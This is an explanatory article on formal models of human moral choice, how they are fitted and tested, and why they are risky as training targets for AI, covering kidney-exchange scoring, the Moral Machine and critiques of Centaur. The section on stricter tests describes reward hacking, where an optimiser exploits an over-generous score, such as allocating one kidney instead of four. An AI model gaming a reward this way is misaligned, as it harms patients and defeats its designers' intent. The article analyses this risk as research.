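# Testing Models of Human Moral Choice Before Training AI on Them

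## How models of moral choice are built and used in training

A descriptive model of moral choice is a formal account of the moral choices people make, as opposed to those they ought to make. Psychologists build such models to find out what drives a judgment, such as how much money would tempt someone to hurt a stranger, or whether people care more about a patient's age or the patient's drinking. Computer scientists fit the same models to people's answers and then let a machine act on them. The fitted model becomes a training target, meaning whatever an AI system learns to maximise or imitate. This is part of value learning, the wider project of inferring what people want from their behaviour or judgments so that an AI can act on it.

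The Moral Machine, the largest survey of this kind, illustrates the gap between describing moral choices and prescribing them. It was a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives, age, sex, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Respondents spared young characters with a probability 0.49 higher than old ones. This result describes what respondents chose, so it does not refute the German ethics commission that declared in 2017 that cars must make no distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow the public here, though they warn of a backlash when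 a car sacrifices children. A car trained on the survey would do what most respondents chose, even if no one had decided that it should.

### From a kidney question to a score

Kidney exchange is a good example of the whole process because one group carried it from the first question to a working simulated system. In an exchange, patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm works out who matches with whom. Often several matchings give the same number of transplants, so the algorithm needs a way to choose among them. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, set out to break these ties using ordinary people's moral judgments.

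The researchers began by asking 100 online workers to name patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and others that it ought not. Participants named age as acceptable 80 times and as unacceptable 10 times. The counts were 53 and 5 for health behaviour such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for general health. The researchers kept these three attributes, so participants' own views on what ought to count determined which attributes the model could include.

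The researchers then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair, making 8,092 choices in total.

In one of those pairs, patient A is 30 and drank heavily, patient B is 70 and hardly drank, and neither has had cancer. With features in the order (old, heavy drinker, cancer), A becomes 0, 1, 0 and B becomes 1, 0, 0. The participant picks A, and the dataset gains one row containing the two lists of numbers and the participant's choice.

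To turn such rows into a score, the group used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores. If the score is a weighted sum of features, and a further parameter β sets how reliably people choose the higher-scoring option, the model reads:

s(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + w₃x₃(A)

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[s(A) − s(B)]))

Here x₁ to x₃ are the features and w₁ to w₃ their weights. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The parameter β is the choice consistency, or inverse temperature. At β = 0 both patients are equally likely to be chosen, and when β is large the higher-scoring patient is chosen almost every time. The plain Bradley-Terry model is the case β = 1. Freedman and colleagues write the same model with p = exp(s), so that the probability of choosing A is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

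In their fitted version with feature weights, the highest-priority patient (30, light drinker, no cancer) has p = 1. Being 70 multiplies that by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and cancer by 0.291. (The published table lists these figures in the wrong rows; the multiplication works only if they are read in order of profile number.) Taking logarithms gives weights of about −2.42, −2.03 and −1.23. Patient A therefore scores −2.03 and patient B −2.42, a difference of 0.39, so the predicted chance that a randomly picked participant prefers A is about 60%.

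In the last step, the algorithm finds the largest number of transplants possible and, among the matchings that reach this number, picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. For the scores, the group used a second set of estimates, with a separate p for each of the eight patients instead of three shared weights.

### Fitting a model and checking it

Fitting means searching for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability the model gives to everything people chose, multiplied together choice by choice. Since the product of thousands of probabilities is tiny, researchers add up logarithms instead:

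log L(w) = Σ log P(the option chosen in comparison j)

Freedman and colleagues give a toy example with three patients and 100 judgments per pair. People pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting scores for a, b and c are p = 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which imply rates of 64%, 71% and 59%. None of these matches exactly. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the model has two free numbers to match three observed rates, and any change that improves one rate makes another worse. The fitted model's log-likelihood is about −193, against −208 for a model that treats all 300 choices as coin tosses.

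A model with enough free parameters can match the choices it was fitted to and still predict badly, so the usual check is held-out accuracy. The researcher splits the choices at random, often four fifths to one fifth, fits the model on the larger part, and counts how often people in the smaller part chose the option the model rated more probable. This guards against memorising noise, but it may not test the model on new questions. In a survey with 28 possible questions, a random split of thousands of choices leaves all 28 in the fitting data, so the held-out part contains only questions the model was fitted on.

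### The main families of model

Weighted-feature models like the one above are the standard type. They are easy to fit, and easy to interpret because each weight shows how much one attribute counts. But they make the strong assumption that heavy drinking, for example, lowers a 30-year-old's score by exactly as much as a 70-year-old's, unless the researcher adds a term that lets the effect vary with age.

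Harm-aversion models come from experiments with real stakes. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes a task in which participants can earn extra money by accepting extra electric shocks, delivered either to themselves or to a stranger. The value of the more harmful option is V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs, where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks and κ is the person's harm aversion. The probability of choosing it is 1 / (1 + exp(−βV)), where β measures how consistently the person chooses the higher-valued option. Offsetting one extra shock takes one unit of money at κ = 0.5 and four units at κ = 0.8. Several of these experiments found a higher average κ for shocks to strangers than for shocks to oneself. People could be giving more weight to a stranger's pain, or they could value money less when they earn it by hurting someone else, and κ alone cannot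 distinguish the two. Brain imaging favoured the second explanation.

Drift-diffusion models account for response times as well as choices. They treat a decision as the build-up of noisy evidence for one option over the other until it reaches a threshold. The drift rate sets how fast the evidence builds and in which direction, and other parameters cover the threshold, any initial bias, and the time spent seeing the question and pressing the key. In *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, the drift rate depends on weighted differences in money and pain. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports that one version, with a constant threshold and a drift rate that depends on how strongly the options conflict, fitted both moral choices and purely perceptual ones. This may point to a shared decision mechanism, but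 it also means that a good fit from such a model is not evidence that it has captured anything specifically moral.

Processing tree models explain a choice by the probabilities of the processes that could produce it, instead of by a score. The CNI model, which *Beyond Trolleyology* sets out, uses three probabilities to explain answers to moral dilemmas: C for following the consequences, N for following a moral norm and I for a general preference for doing nothing. Researchers write each dilemma in four versions, so that the norm either forbids or demands the action, and the action does either more good than harm or more harm than good. If a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, a person declines to act with probability (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I. The first term is the probability that the person follows the norm and not the consequences, and the second is the probability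 that the person follows neither and prefers to do nothing.

People often report using cruder methods than these. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Ten of them applied thresholds to a feature or treated it non-linearly in some other way. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others tallied, counting the features in each patient's favour and picking the patient with more. Someone tallying for patients A and B above would count one point each and have no preference, whereas the weighted model gives 60%. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models based on such reports. Each feature first passes through a learned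 editing rule, which may threshold, rescale or ignore it, and a fixed rule such as tallying or Bradley-Terry then combines the results. On kidney decisions, these models were at least as accurate as earlier ones.

The models at the far end are neural networks and language models fitted directly to choices, with little or no theory about how people decide. Whether this works depends a good deal on the amount of data. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews contests to predict which of two gambles people would take. Models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning when there were 90 pairs of gambles, but an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory when there were more than 10,000. Those choices were about money, and 10,000 distinct moral dilemmas with many answers to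 each would be a large dataset for moral psychology. Ho and Griffiths also distinguish accuracy in the setting a model has data for from the ability to generalize to new settings, which they think machine learning is likely to keep struggling with.

### What people have built with them

Freedman and colleagues tested their kidney scores in 20 simulated runs of five years each. About 62% of patients found a match whether or not the scores were used to break ties, but the scores changed which patients matched. With the scores, the most-favoured type of patient matched nearly twice as often as the least-favoured, and almost all of the difference fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made little difference, so only the ranking mattered for breaking ties. The group presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend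 using the scores in a real exchange.

Using one set of scores for everybody hides disagreement. Some participants preferred the heavy drinker to the light one, but an algorithm with fixed scores never ranks the heavy drinker higher. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, refitted the same survey data using a bell-shaped distribution of weights across people instead of one set. Each time a new patient and donor entered the simulated exchange, the program drew fresh weights from that distribution and used them to score the patients this donor could help. Freedman then measured each matched patient's rank, from 1 to 8, under those weights. The median of the average rank was 3.24, better than 3.66 for fixed scores and 4.06 with no moral weighting. This is a real improvement, but only as measured by the fitted model. The preferences used to judge the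 matches came from the same distribution used to choose them, and no new people evaluated the results.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons from the Moral Machine survey to fit a separate weighted-feature model to each of 1,303,778 people. Each model had 23 features and used a bell-curve version of the choice formula. The weights were then averaged into one summary model, which a car could consult in a split second. The summary model's choice agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. These percentages measure how little the averaging loses, not how accurately the system predicts people's choices, and they would be just as high if the individual models were poor.

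The models of individual voters may well have been poor, since each rested on about 14 answers. In the group's simulations with artificial voters, the system picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. A related project on food donations, where many participants answered as many as 100 questions, predicted their comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. At least one later project with the Moral Machine data, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), fits one model per country instead of one per person because each person gave too few answers.

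The most widespread use by far is as a reward model, a learned function that scores outcomes or answers and supplies the signal for training. In the standard recipe for language models, people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers replace the weighted sum with a neural network, which they fit by maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Cousins and colleagues group this preference learning with the allocation systems above because, in each case, developers choose a type of function in advance, trust it to predict human decisions, and do not check whether it resembles the way people decide.

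Language models can also stand in for particular people. In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, a paper from a 2026 AI conference, Deng, Wang and colleagues had 200 participants each answer yes or no to 300 everyday moral dilemmas. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model by present standards, on the pooled answers of 120 people, then tuned a copy to each individual with around 200 of that person's answers. On held-out answers from the same individuals, with a four-to-one split, the personal models were right 63.4% of the time and the group model 60.2%. This accuracy is modest for yes-or-no questions, but the personal models still helped the researchers pick dilemmas on which two participants would disagree. Pairs disagreed on these dilemmas 6 percentage points more often than on dilemmas picked with an untuned model, and when they did disagree, they took the predicted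 sides 29 points more often.

### Why a training target needs stricter tests

Keswani and colleagues point out that moral psychologists value computational models mainly for their power to explain, while AI researchers want them to predict and simulate. A theory can be wrong in places and still explain something. For example, a psychologist who finds that κ is higher for strangers than for oneself has learned something, even if the formula fails for very large sums of money. Other researchers will find and debate that failure, and it harms no one in the meantime.

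A model used as a training target must cover cases that were not in the survey. The kidney survey used only two ages, 30 and 70, but a real exchange also has patients who are 50. The data cannot show whether people would place these patients halfway between the other two or, like the interviewees who used thresholds, group them with the young. Freedman and colleagues write that a system which extrapolates must have learned underlying moral principles rather than surface features that predict judgments only in the training set. Held-out accuracy on a random split cannot show which of these a system has learned.

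The other difference is that an optimising system searches for the highest score, so it will favour any option the model scores too highly. Cousins and colleagues warn that an unsuitable type of model invites reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Even the eight-patient kidney model could be exploited this way. It gives a healthy 30-year-old light drinker a score of 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission 0.236. These scores describe people's choices between the two reasonably well, but Noothigattu and colleagues object that a patient whom people prefer nine times in ten is not necessarily worth nine times as much. An algorithm free to maximise the total score would give one kidney to the first patient rather than four kidneys to four patients like the second, because four scores of 0.236 add up to less than 1. Freedman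 and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, because no participant had compared one patient with several.

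## Why a close fit is weak evidence for a model

Researchers usually defend a model of choice by showing that it fits, meaning that its predictions come close to what people chose once they have tuned its parameters. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler called this a mistake. They argued that a reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and how likely they were to begin with. They added that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress.

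### Fitting a pattern and its opposite

Suppose researchers adapt the kidney survey and ask 100 people to choose between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who both drink lightly. They ask another 100 people to choose between patients of the same ages who both drink heavily. In the simple weighted model, heavy drinking changes both patients' scores by the same amount, so the share of people choosing the younger patient must be the same in both questions. It could be 70% in both or 90% in both, but not 80% in one and 60% in the other.

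Now add a term that lets the effect of age depend on drinking:

s = w₁·old + w₂·heavy + w₁₂·old·heavy

With w₁ = −1.39 and w₁₂ = 0.98, the model predicts 80% for the light drinkers and 60% for the heavy drinkers. With w₁ = −0.41 and w₁₂ = −0.98, it predicts 60% and 80%. It can match any two percentages between 0 and 100. A psychologist who observed 80% and 60% might conclude that age matters less once both patients have damaged their own health, and one who observed 60% and 80% could find an explanation for that too. The model would fit perfectly in both cases, so the fit can't be evidence for either explanation.

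The simple model predicts equal percentages, so unequal ones would count against it. How strongly equal percentages support the model depends on the amount of data. If 20 people answer each question and 70% choose the younger patient both times, the true percentages could still differ by up to about 28 points in either direction. With 289 people per question, as in the actual survey, that margin is about 7 points.

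A theory can also exclude many results while taking little risk. A theory on which most people never prefer a 70-year-old to an otherwise identical 30-year-old excludes three quarters of all possible pairs of percentages, since neither percentage may fall below 50. But anyone who has seen the Moral Machine data would already consider the excluded results unlikely, so their absence is weak evidence for the theory. Roberts and Pashler advise working out what a theory predicts, checking how firmly the results agree, and asking whether plausible alternative results would have contradicted it.

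### Penalties and advance predictions

A common remedy is to penalise a model for its flexibility. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this by counting parameters:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

Here k is the number of free parameters, L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting values, and a lower AIC is better. Suppose 71 of the first 100 people and 69 of the second 100 choose the younger patient. The simple model predicts 70% for both groups. The flexible model fits both numbers exactly, but its log-likelihood is only about 0.05 higher. The extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC and the better fit subtracts about 0.1, so the simple model has the lower AIC. If the numbers are 80 and 60, the better fit subtracts about 9.7 and the flexible model has the lower AIC.

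The weakness of the AIC is that it penalises every parameter equally, even though some can bend the predictions in any direction and others barely move them. Bayes factors address this by comparing how probable each model made the data, averaged over all the parameter values that seemed plausible in advance. Suppose every choice rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. The flexible model then gives each of the 101 × 101 possible results the same probability, 1 in 10,201. The simple model puts most of its probability on results where the two numbers are close, and gives 71 and 69 a probability of about 1 in 1,700. That is six times the flexible model's probability, even though the flexible model fits better. For 80 and 60, the simple model's probability drops to about 1 in 192,000, and the evidence favours the flexible model by 19 to 1.

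Another method, normalised maximum likelihood, divides a model's best fit to the actual data by the sum of its best fits to every possible dataset. Cross-validation repeats the held-out test on different splits of the data. It penalises flexibility indirectly, because a model that has fitted noise predicts the held-out choices badly. All of these methods mostly rank models against each other, so the top-ranked model may still be a poor one.

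In Wolf Vanpaemel's 2020 proposal for stronger theory tests, the researcher states before any fitting which parameter values the theory makes plausible and works out which results follow from them. The researcher also writes down which results would be plausible leaving the theory aside. A theory passes a strong test when it allows only a small part of those plausible results and the data fall in that part. In the example, a psychologist who believes that heavy drinking weakens the effect of age would have to commit to a positive w₁₂ in advance. A result of 60% and 80% would then contradict the theory, whereas a model fitted afterwards would accommodate it. The test depends heavily on the ranges the researcher writes down, and two researchers may disagree about what was plausible.

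### Can flexibility be measured?

Roberts and Pashler ask what a theory could not have fitted. In 2015, Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed a way to measure this, called model flexibility analysis, which calculates the proportion of all possible data patterns that a model can predict. If we divide each percentage in the kidney example into ten bands, there are 100 possible combinations. The flexible model can predict all of them, while the simple model can predict only the ten in which both percentages fall in the same band.

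*Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit* (Evans, Howard and colleagues, 2017) objects that this proportion is not a reliable measure of complexity. The paper shows that the measure can fail even with nested models, where there should be no doubt about which model is more complex because one is a special case of the other. The simple kidney model, for example, is the flexible one with w₁₂ set to zero. The paper recommends Bayes factors, normalised maximum likelihood or cross-validation instead.

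The economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues have since proposed two measures that belong together. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

For the earlier result of 80% and 60%, guessing 50% for both questions gives an average squared error of 0.05. The simple model's best prediction, 70% for both, has an error of 0.01. If we treat the observed percentages as exact, the lowest achievable error is zero, so the simple model's completeness is 80% and the flexible model's is 100%. With real data, the lowest achievable error depends on the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach given how often people contradict themselves.

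To measure a model's restrictiveness, the researcher generates random results, fits the model to each one, and divides the model's average error by that of the naive guess. A model that can fit anything scores 0. If both percentages can fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the simple model scores 0.5 and the flexible model scores 0. The flexible model's perfect completeness is therefore weak evidence for it, because it would have fit any other result just as well.

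However, a model's restrictiveness depends on which made-up data the researcher allows. If we generate only results in which a majority favours the younger patient, the simple model's restrictiveness falls from 0.5 to 0.125, even though the model has not become more flexible. Nobody expected many of the results it ruled out. This is Roberts and Pashler's point about plausible alternatives, and there is no formula for deciding which alternatives were plausible.

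### Letting the model make the choices

All these methods score a model on data that people produced. A generative test has the fitted model produce the behaviour itself, and the researcher then looks for known human patterns in it. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, describe a procedure for tasks with repeated choices, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick the pattern that the experiment was designed to reveal.
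2. Give the model the instructions and the first question, and draw a choice at random according to the model's own probabilities.
3. Add that choice, and whatever feedback it would have earned, to the model's history. Do not add what a person chose.
4. Continue to the end of the task, and repeat the run many times with different random numbers.
5. Compute the same statistics for the simulated participants as for the real ones and compare them.

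Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin argued in 2017 that cognitive modellers need such simulations to show where a model is wrong. Namazova and colleagues retell one of their examples, a learning task in which a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap without warning halfway through. People notice after several trials and switch. A model that ignores the payouts and repeats the previous choice with some fixed probability predicts nearly every trial correctly except those around the switch, because people mostly stay with the same machine. But when the model runs on its own choices, it tends to stay with whichever machine it started on, and the swap has no effect on it.

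Surveys of moral dilemmas rarely give feedback, so this failure is less likely, but the test still applies. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed cared whether a kidney patient had dependents but not how many. A weighted model that counts dependents might predict most of their choices, because patients often differ in whether they have any. But for patients with one, two, three and four dependents, the fitted model will predict a steadily stronger preference, while these people's preference would stay the same.

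*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) proposes a stricter test. The researcher changes the conditions in ways that are new to the model, then compares the whole distribution of behaviour the model generates with the distribution people produce. The model passes if the two differ by less than a tolerance that allows for measurement noise and chance variation. This is close to the test a training target needs, because an AI system will apply the model in conditions that its designers never sampled.

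### Centaur's record as a predictor

Centaur is a good case to study because it has an unusually strong predictive record and several groups have tried to make it fail. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), built it from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters made by Meta. They trained Llama further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments transcribed into text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The tasks include playing slot machines, sorting shapes and remembering letters. The training kept Llama's original parameters fixed and adjusted a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to make the human responses more probable.

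The group trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the response a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a set of specialised cognitive models 0.56. These scores correspond to a (geometric) average probability for the actual response of about 64% for Centaur and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Namazova and colleagues point out that the comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit them to each person separately, but here one set of parameters had to fit everyone.

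Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. When they replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the cognitive model 0.61. In a slot-machine task with three machines instead of two, the scores were 0.42 and 0.98. They report that Centaur also captured choices in the Moral Machine experiment, which is not in Psych-101.

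These results are better evidence than a close fit. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur could model data from any domain, including data that humans did not generate, and calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This is a fair description of the training method, which would have adapted Llama to almost any records. But the parameters are fixed after training, so the model's predictions about a new experiment can be wrong. It is harder to tell whether correct predictions are right for a reason that will carry over to further cases.

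Other models may fit people's choices as well as Centaur does, but for different reasons. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models retrieved information about one of Centaur's main tasks, without training them on it. These models fit people's choices comparably to Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. If models with no training on the task fit about as well, Centaur's fit does not show that it has captured how people do the task.

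### Centaur as a simulated participant

The original paper does include generative tests. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice or six. Centaur playing on its own earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78, which is within the three-point margin Binz and colleagues had set. They also report that Centaur explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. In another task, people tend to use one of two learning strategies, and the simulated participants used the same two strategies and mixtures of them.

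Namazova and colleagues ran the horizon task too and reached a different conclusion. With six choices left, people try the machine they know less about more often, because they still have time to use what they learn, and then settle on the better one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it played alone, it didn't explore more when it had more choices left, and its good choices didn't increase as much as people's did. Average earnings are a loose check, since quite different strategies can earn similar amounts. But the two groups also disagree about how Centaur explores, and resolving that would require running both analyses on the same simulations.

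The slot-machine task with the swap showed a sharper contrast. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but Llama's own choices reversed more realistically after the swap. Centaur's reversed more weakly, and in some runs it never left the machine that had stopped paying. The choices used for comparison came from a standard learning model rather than from people, so strictly the result shows only that Centaur departs from a theory of human learning. The third task, which Centaur had not trained on, used human data. Participants sort cards by a hidden rule that changes from time to time. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one, and a specialised model with four parameters beat it at both prediction and simulation.

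Jeffery Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur too. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, they found its short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* similarly argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. It also argues, much as Roberts and Pashler would, that nobody had subjected Centaur to a severe test.

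### Does Centaur use the task or the answer pattern?

Each Psych-101 record contains a person's earlier choices, and people often repeat their choices. So a model might predict the next choice from the previous ones and make little use of the question. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that Centaur beat specialised cognitive models even with no task in its input. They also report that Centaur did worse than those models on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

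Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the input for the four tasks on which Centaur did best. One version had no instructions, another had only the sequence of choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks with missing or false instructions, and on two of the four with only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. However, it did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of the information they removed.

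The result with the false instruction is weaker evidence against Centaur than it first appears. The text after the instruction shows a participant who keeps pressing other keys, so a model meant to predict this participant should predict more of the same, regardless of the instruction. The condition with only choices is stronger evidence, but it reflects as much on the cognitive models as on Centaur. On two tasks, those models did not capture patterns that are visible in the sequence of answers alone.

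A larger study points the other way. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on the same Psych-101 data. For eight of them they removed information step by step in 27 experiments and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing was left:

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL with the full text)

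Here NLL is the negative log-likelihood and ln k is the score for guessing among k options, so R is 1 when nothing is lost and 0 at chance. Removing the instructions left R at 0.84. Cutting the instructions down to the list of possible answers and replacing the content of the questions and feedback with vague phrases such as "some points" or "a shape" lowered R to −0.12. With only the choice history and that list, R was −0.26. Oh and Gobet conclude that choice history is not enough and that the high scores Xie and Zhu obtained from it do not hold across experiments in general.

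This is good evidence that such models use the text of the questions, but weaker evidence about how well they could predict choices from the choice history alone. A score below chance means that a model's predictions are confidently wrong, as one might expect when the text is unlike anything in its training data. The models tested were also smaller relatives of Centaur, so the finding may not fully apply to Centaur itself.

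Oh and Gobet's other result matters more for choosing a training target. On new participants in familiar experiments, the eight models were nearly indistinguishable, with scores between 0.509 and 0.537. On eighteen new experiments, the same models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Only three of the fourteen trained models did better on the new experiments than an ordinary language model not trained on human choices. Comparing the models on the familiar experiments would have given almost no indication of which would do well on the new ones.

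### Replies and newer work on Centaur

Live Science asked the Centaur team about a newer study critical of the model but received no answer before publication. Members of the team have since published *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times as large as Psych-101. On tasks outside its training set, Centaur predicted people better than the model it came from, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This supports the claim that Centaur generalises, but it doesn't answer Namazova and colleagues, because it again tested how well Centaur predicts human choices, not how well it generates them.

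In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) accept that Centaur does not always choose as people do, and ask whether it can still be useful. Some of them also worked on Centaur, and Strittmatter worked on Namazova and colleagues' critique. They had language models invent theories of how people choose between two products, design experiments to distinguish them, and use Centaur's simulated choices to decide which theory to keep. After 25 rounds, they tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.161 for tallying, which some kidney interviewees also used. Theories found by the same method with human participants had an error of 0.018, but the researchers had derived those theories from these ten experiments.

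Jagadish and colleagues suggest that a simulator can be less accurate when choosing between theories than when estimating behaviour precisely, because it only has to be right about the regularities on which the theories disagree. They expect simulation to become unreliable when the theories make similar predictions or the experiments differ greatly from Centaur's training data, and they recommend switching to human participants in those cases. Their procedure also draws each simulated participant's parameter values at random from ranges set in advance, so a theory can't be chosen just because its parameters were tuned to fit the data closely afterwards.

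A reward model has to score every outcome the AI system considers, and nobody collects human data to check each score. The success with product choices is therefore a reason to use an imperfect simulator to propose theories of moral choice, but it is little reason to train AI on the simulator's answers.

### How high agreement on moral judgments misleads

Studies that compare language models with people often report a correlation, which measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of people call four actions permissible, and a model gives 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model is off by 25 percentage points on average and gives majority approval to all four actions, two of which most people reject.

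Whether a model's scores must be accurate or only rank the options correctly depends on how they are used. The kidney algorithm used scores only to break ties, so a correct ranking was enough. A system that weighs how wrong an action is against other goals, or refuses any action that scores below a threshold, needs accurate scores. Some developers now aim for this accuracy. The training data for Chiron, a model described in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), include simulated respondents whose answers are meant to match the averages, spread and effect sizes in human experiments.

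*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares simulated participants with published human studies. When people showed an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. Excluding human effects close to zero, 54% of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size. In one task, people's choices reversed when the wording changed from gains to losses, but the simulated participants often took the certain option with both wordings.

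An older study shows how differently the measures can behave on moral questions. Nie, Zhang and colleagues, in *MoCa* (2023), collected 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers, and 144 stories about causation from twenty others. They asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. The language models they tested are long obsolete, so the scores are history, but the problem with the scoring is not. For the moral dilemmas they reported several measures, including:

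| Model | Same verdict as people | Ranking (0.5 is chance) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.9% | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Claude v1 | 37.1% | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Alpaca-7B | 32.3% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-v2) | 32.3% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| The same, with an optimised prompt | 40.4% | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The verdict could be yes, no or ambiguous. The ranking column shows how well a model separated actions people clearly accepted from those they clearly rejected. GPT-4 was good at this and Alpaca was worse than chance, yet their average errors were almost identical. The optimised prompt for GPT-3.5, which included the statement "James is a consequentialist", improved its verdicts and average error but made its ranking much worse. Someone who looked only at the verdicts would have called that prompt a success. Even the top verdict score was poor. People were split on 29 of the 62 dilemmas,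 so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8%.

Nie and colleagues then measured how each factor in the stories affected the answers. Experts had labelled each story with the factors that psychologists had varied, such as whether a harm was avoidable. For each factor, the researchers subtracted the average probability of a "yes" in stories with one value from the average in stories with the other. People were more willing to permit a harm that was a side effect than one that was the means to a good end, but no model showed a clear preference of this kind. Three models, including GPT-4, gave much more weight than the other models to whether the harm would have happened anyway. People found it more permissible to cause harm when their own life was also at stake, whereas GPT-4 leaned towards actions that benefited others.

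The causation stories gave the clearest mismatch. A later version of GPT-3.5 (davinci-v3) had the best ranking score of any model in the comparison. People tend to blame an outcome on whoever broke a rule, such as a ban on using a computer in the morning, but this model leaned strongly towards events that were merely unusual. It could agree with people on many stories because rule-breakers often also do something unusual, but it would disagree with them wherever a rule-breaker did something ordinary.

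With only 62 dilemmas and five moral factors, these estimates are rough, and some of the differences between models could be due to chance. Nie and colleagues also suggest that we may not want a machine to share the human preference for saving oneself. A developer can decide this only after seeing the factors separately, which a single agreement score does not show.

Developers also can't assume that newer assistants predict people's responses well. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues compared language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training made predictions worse in every model family tested, and the loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Giving a model a participant's age, gender, nationality and other details barely improved its predictions.

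## Whether a model's parameters can be recovered from choices

Fitting software returns a value for every parameter, even when the choices contain too little information to determine it. Researchers then interpret these values as facts about people, for instance that one person is more averse to harming strangers than another. This interpretation requires the parameters to be identifiable, which means that the data single out one set of values. If many sets predict the data equally well, the set returned depends partly on the software.

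### Different values, identical choices

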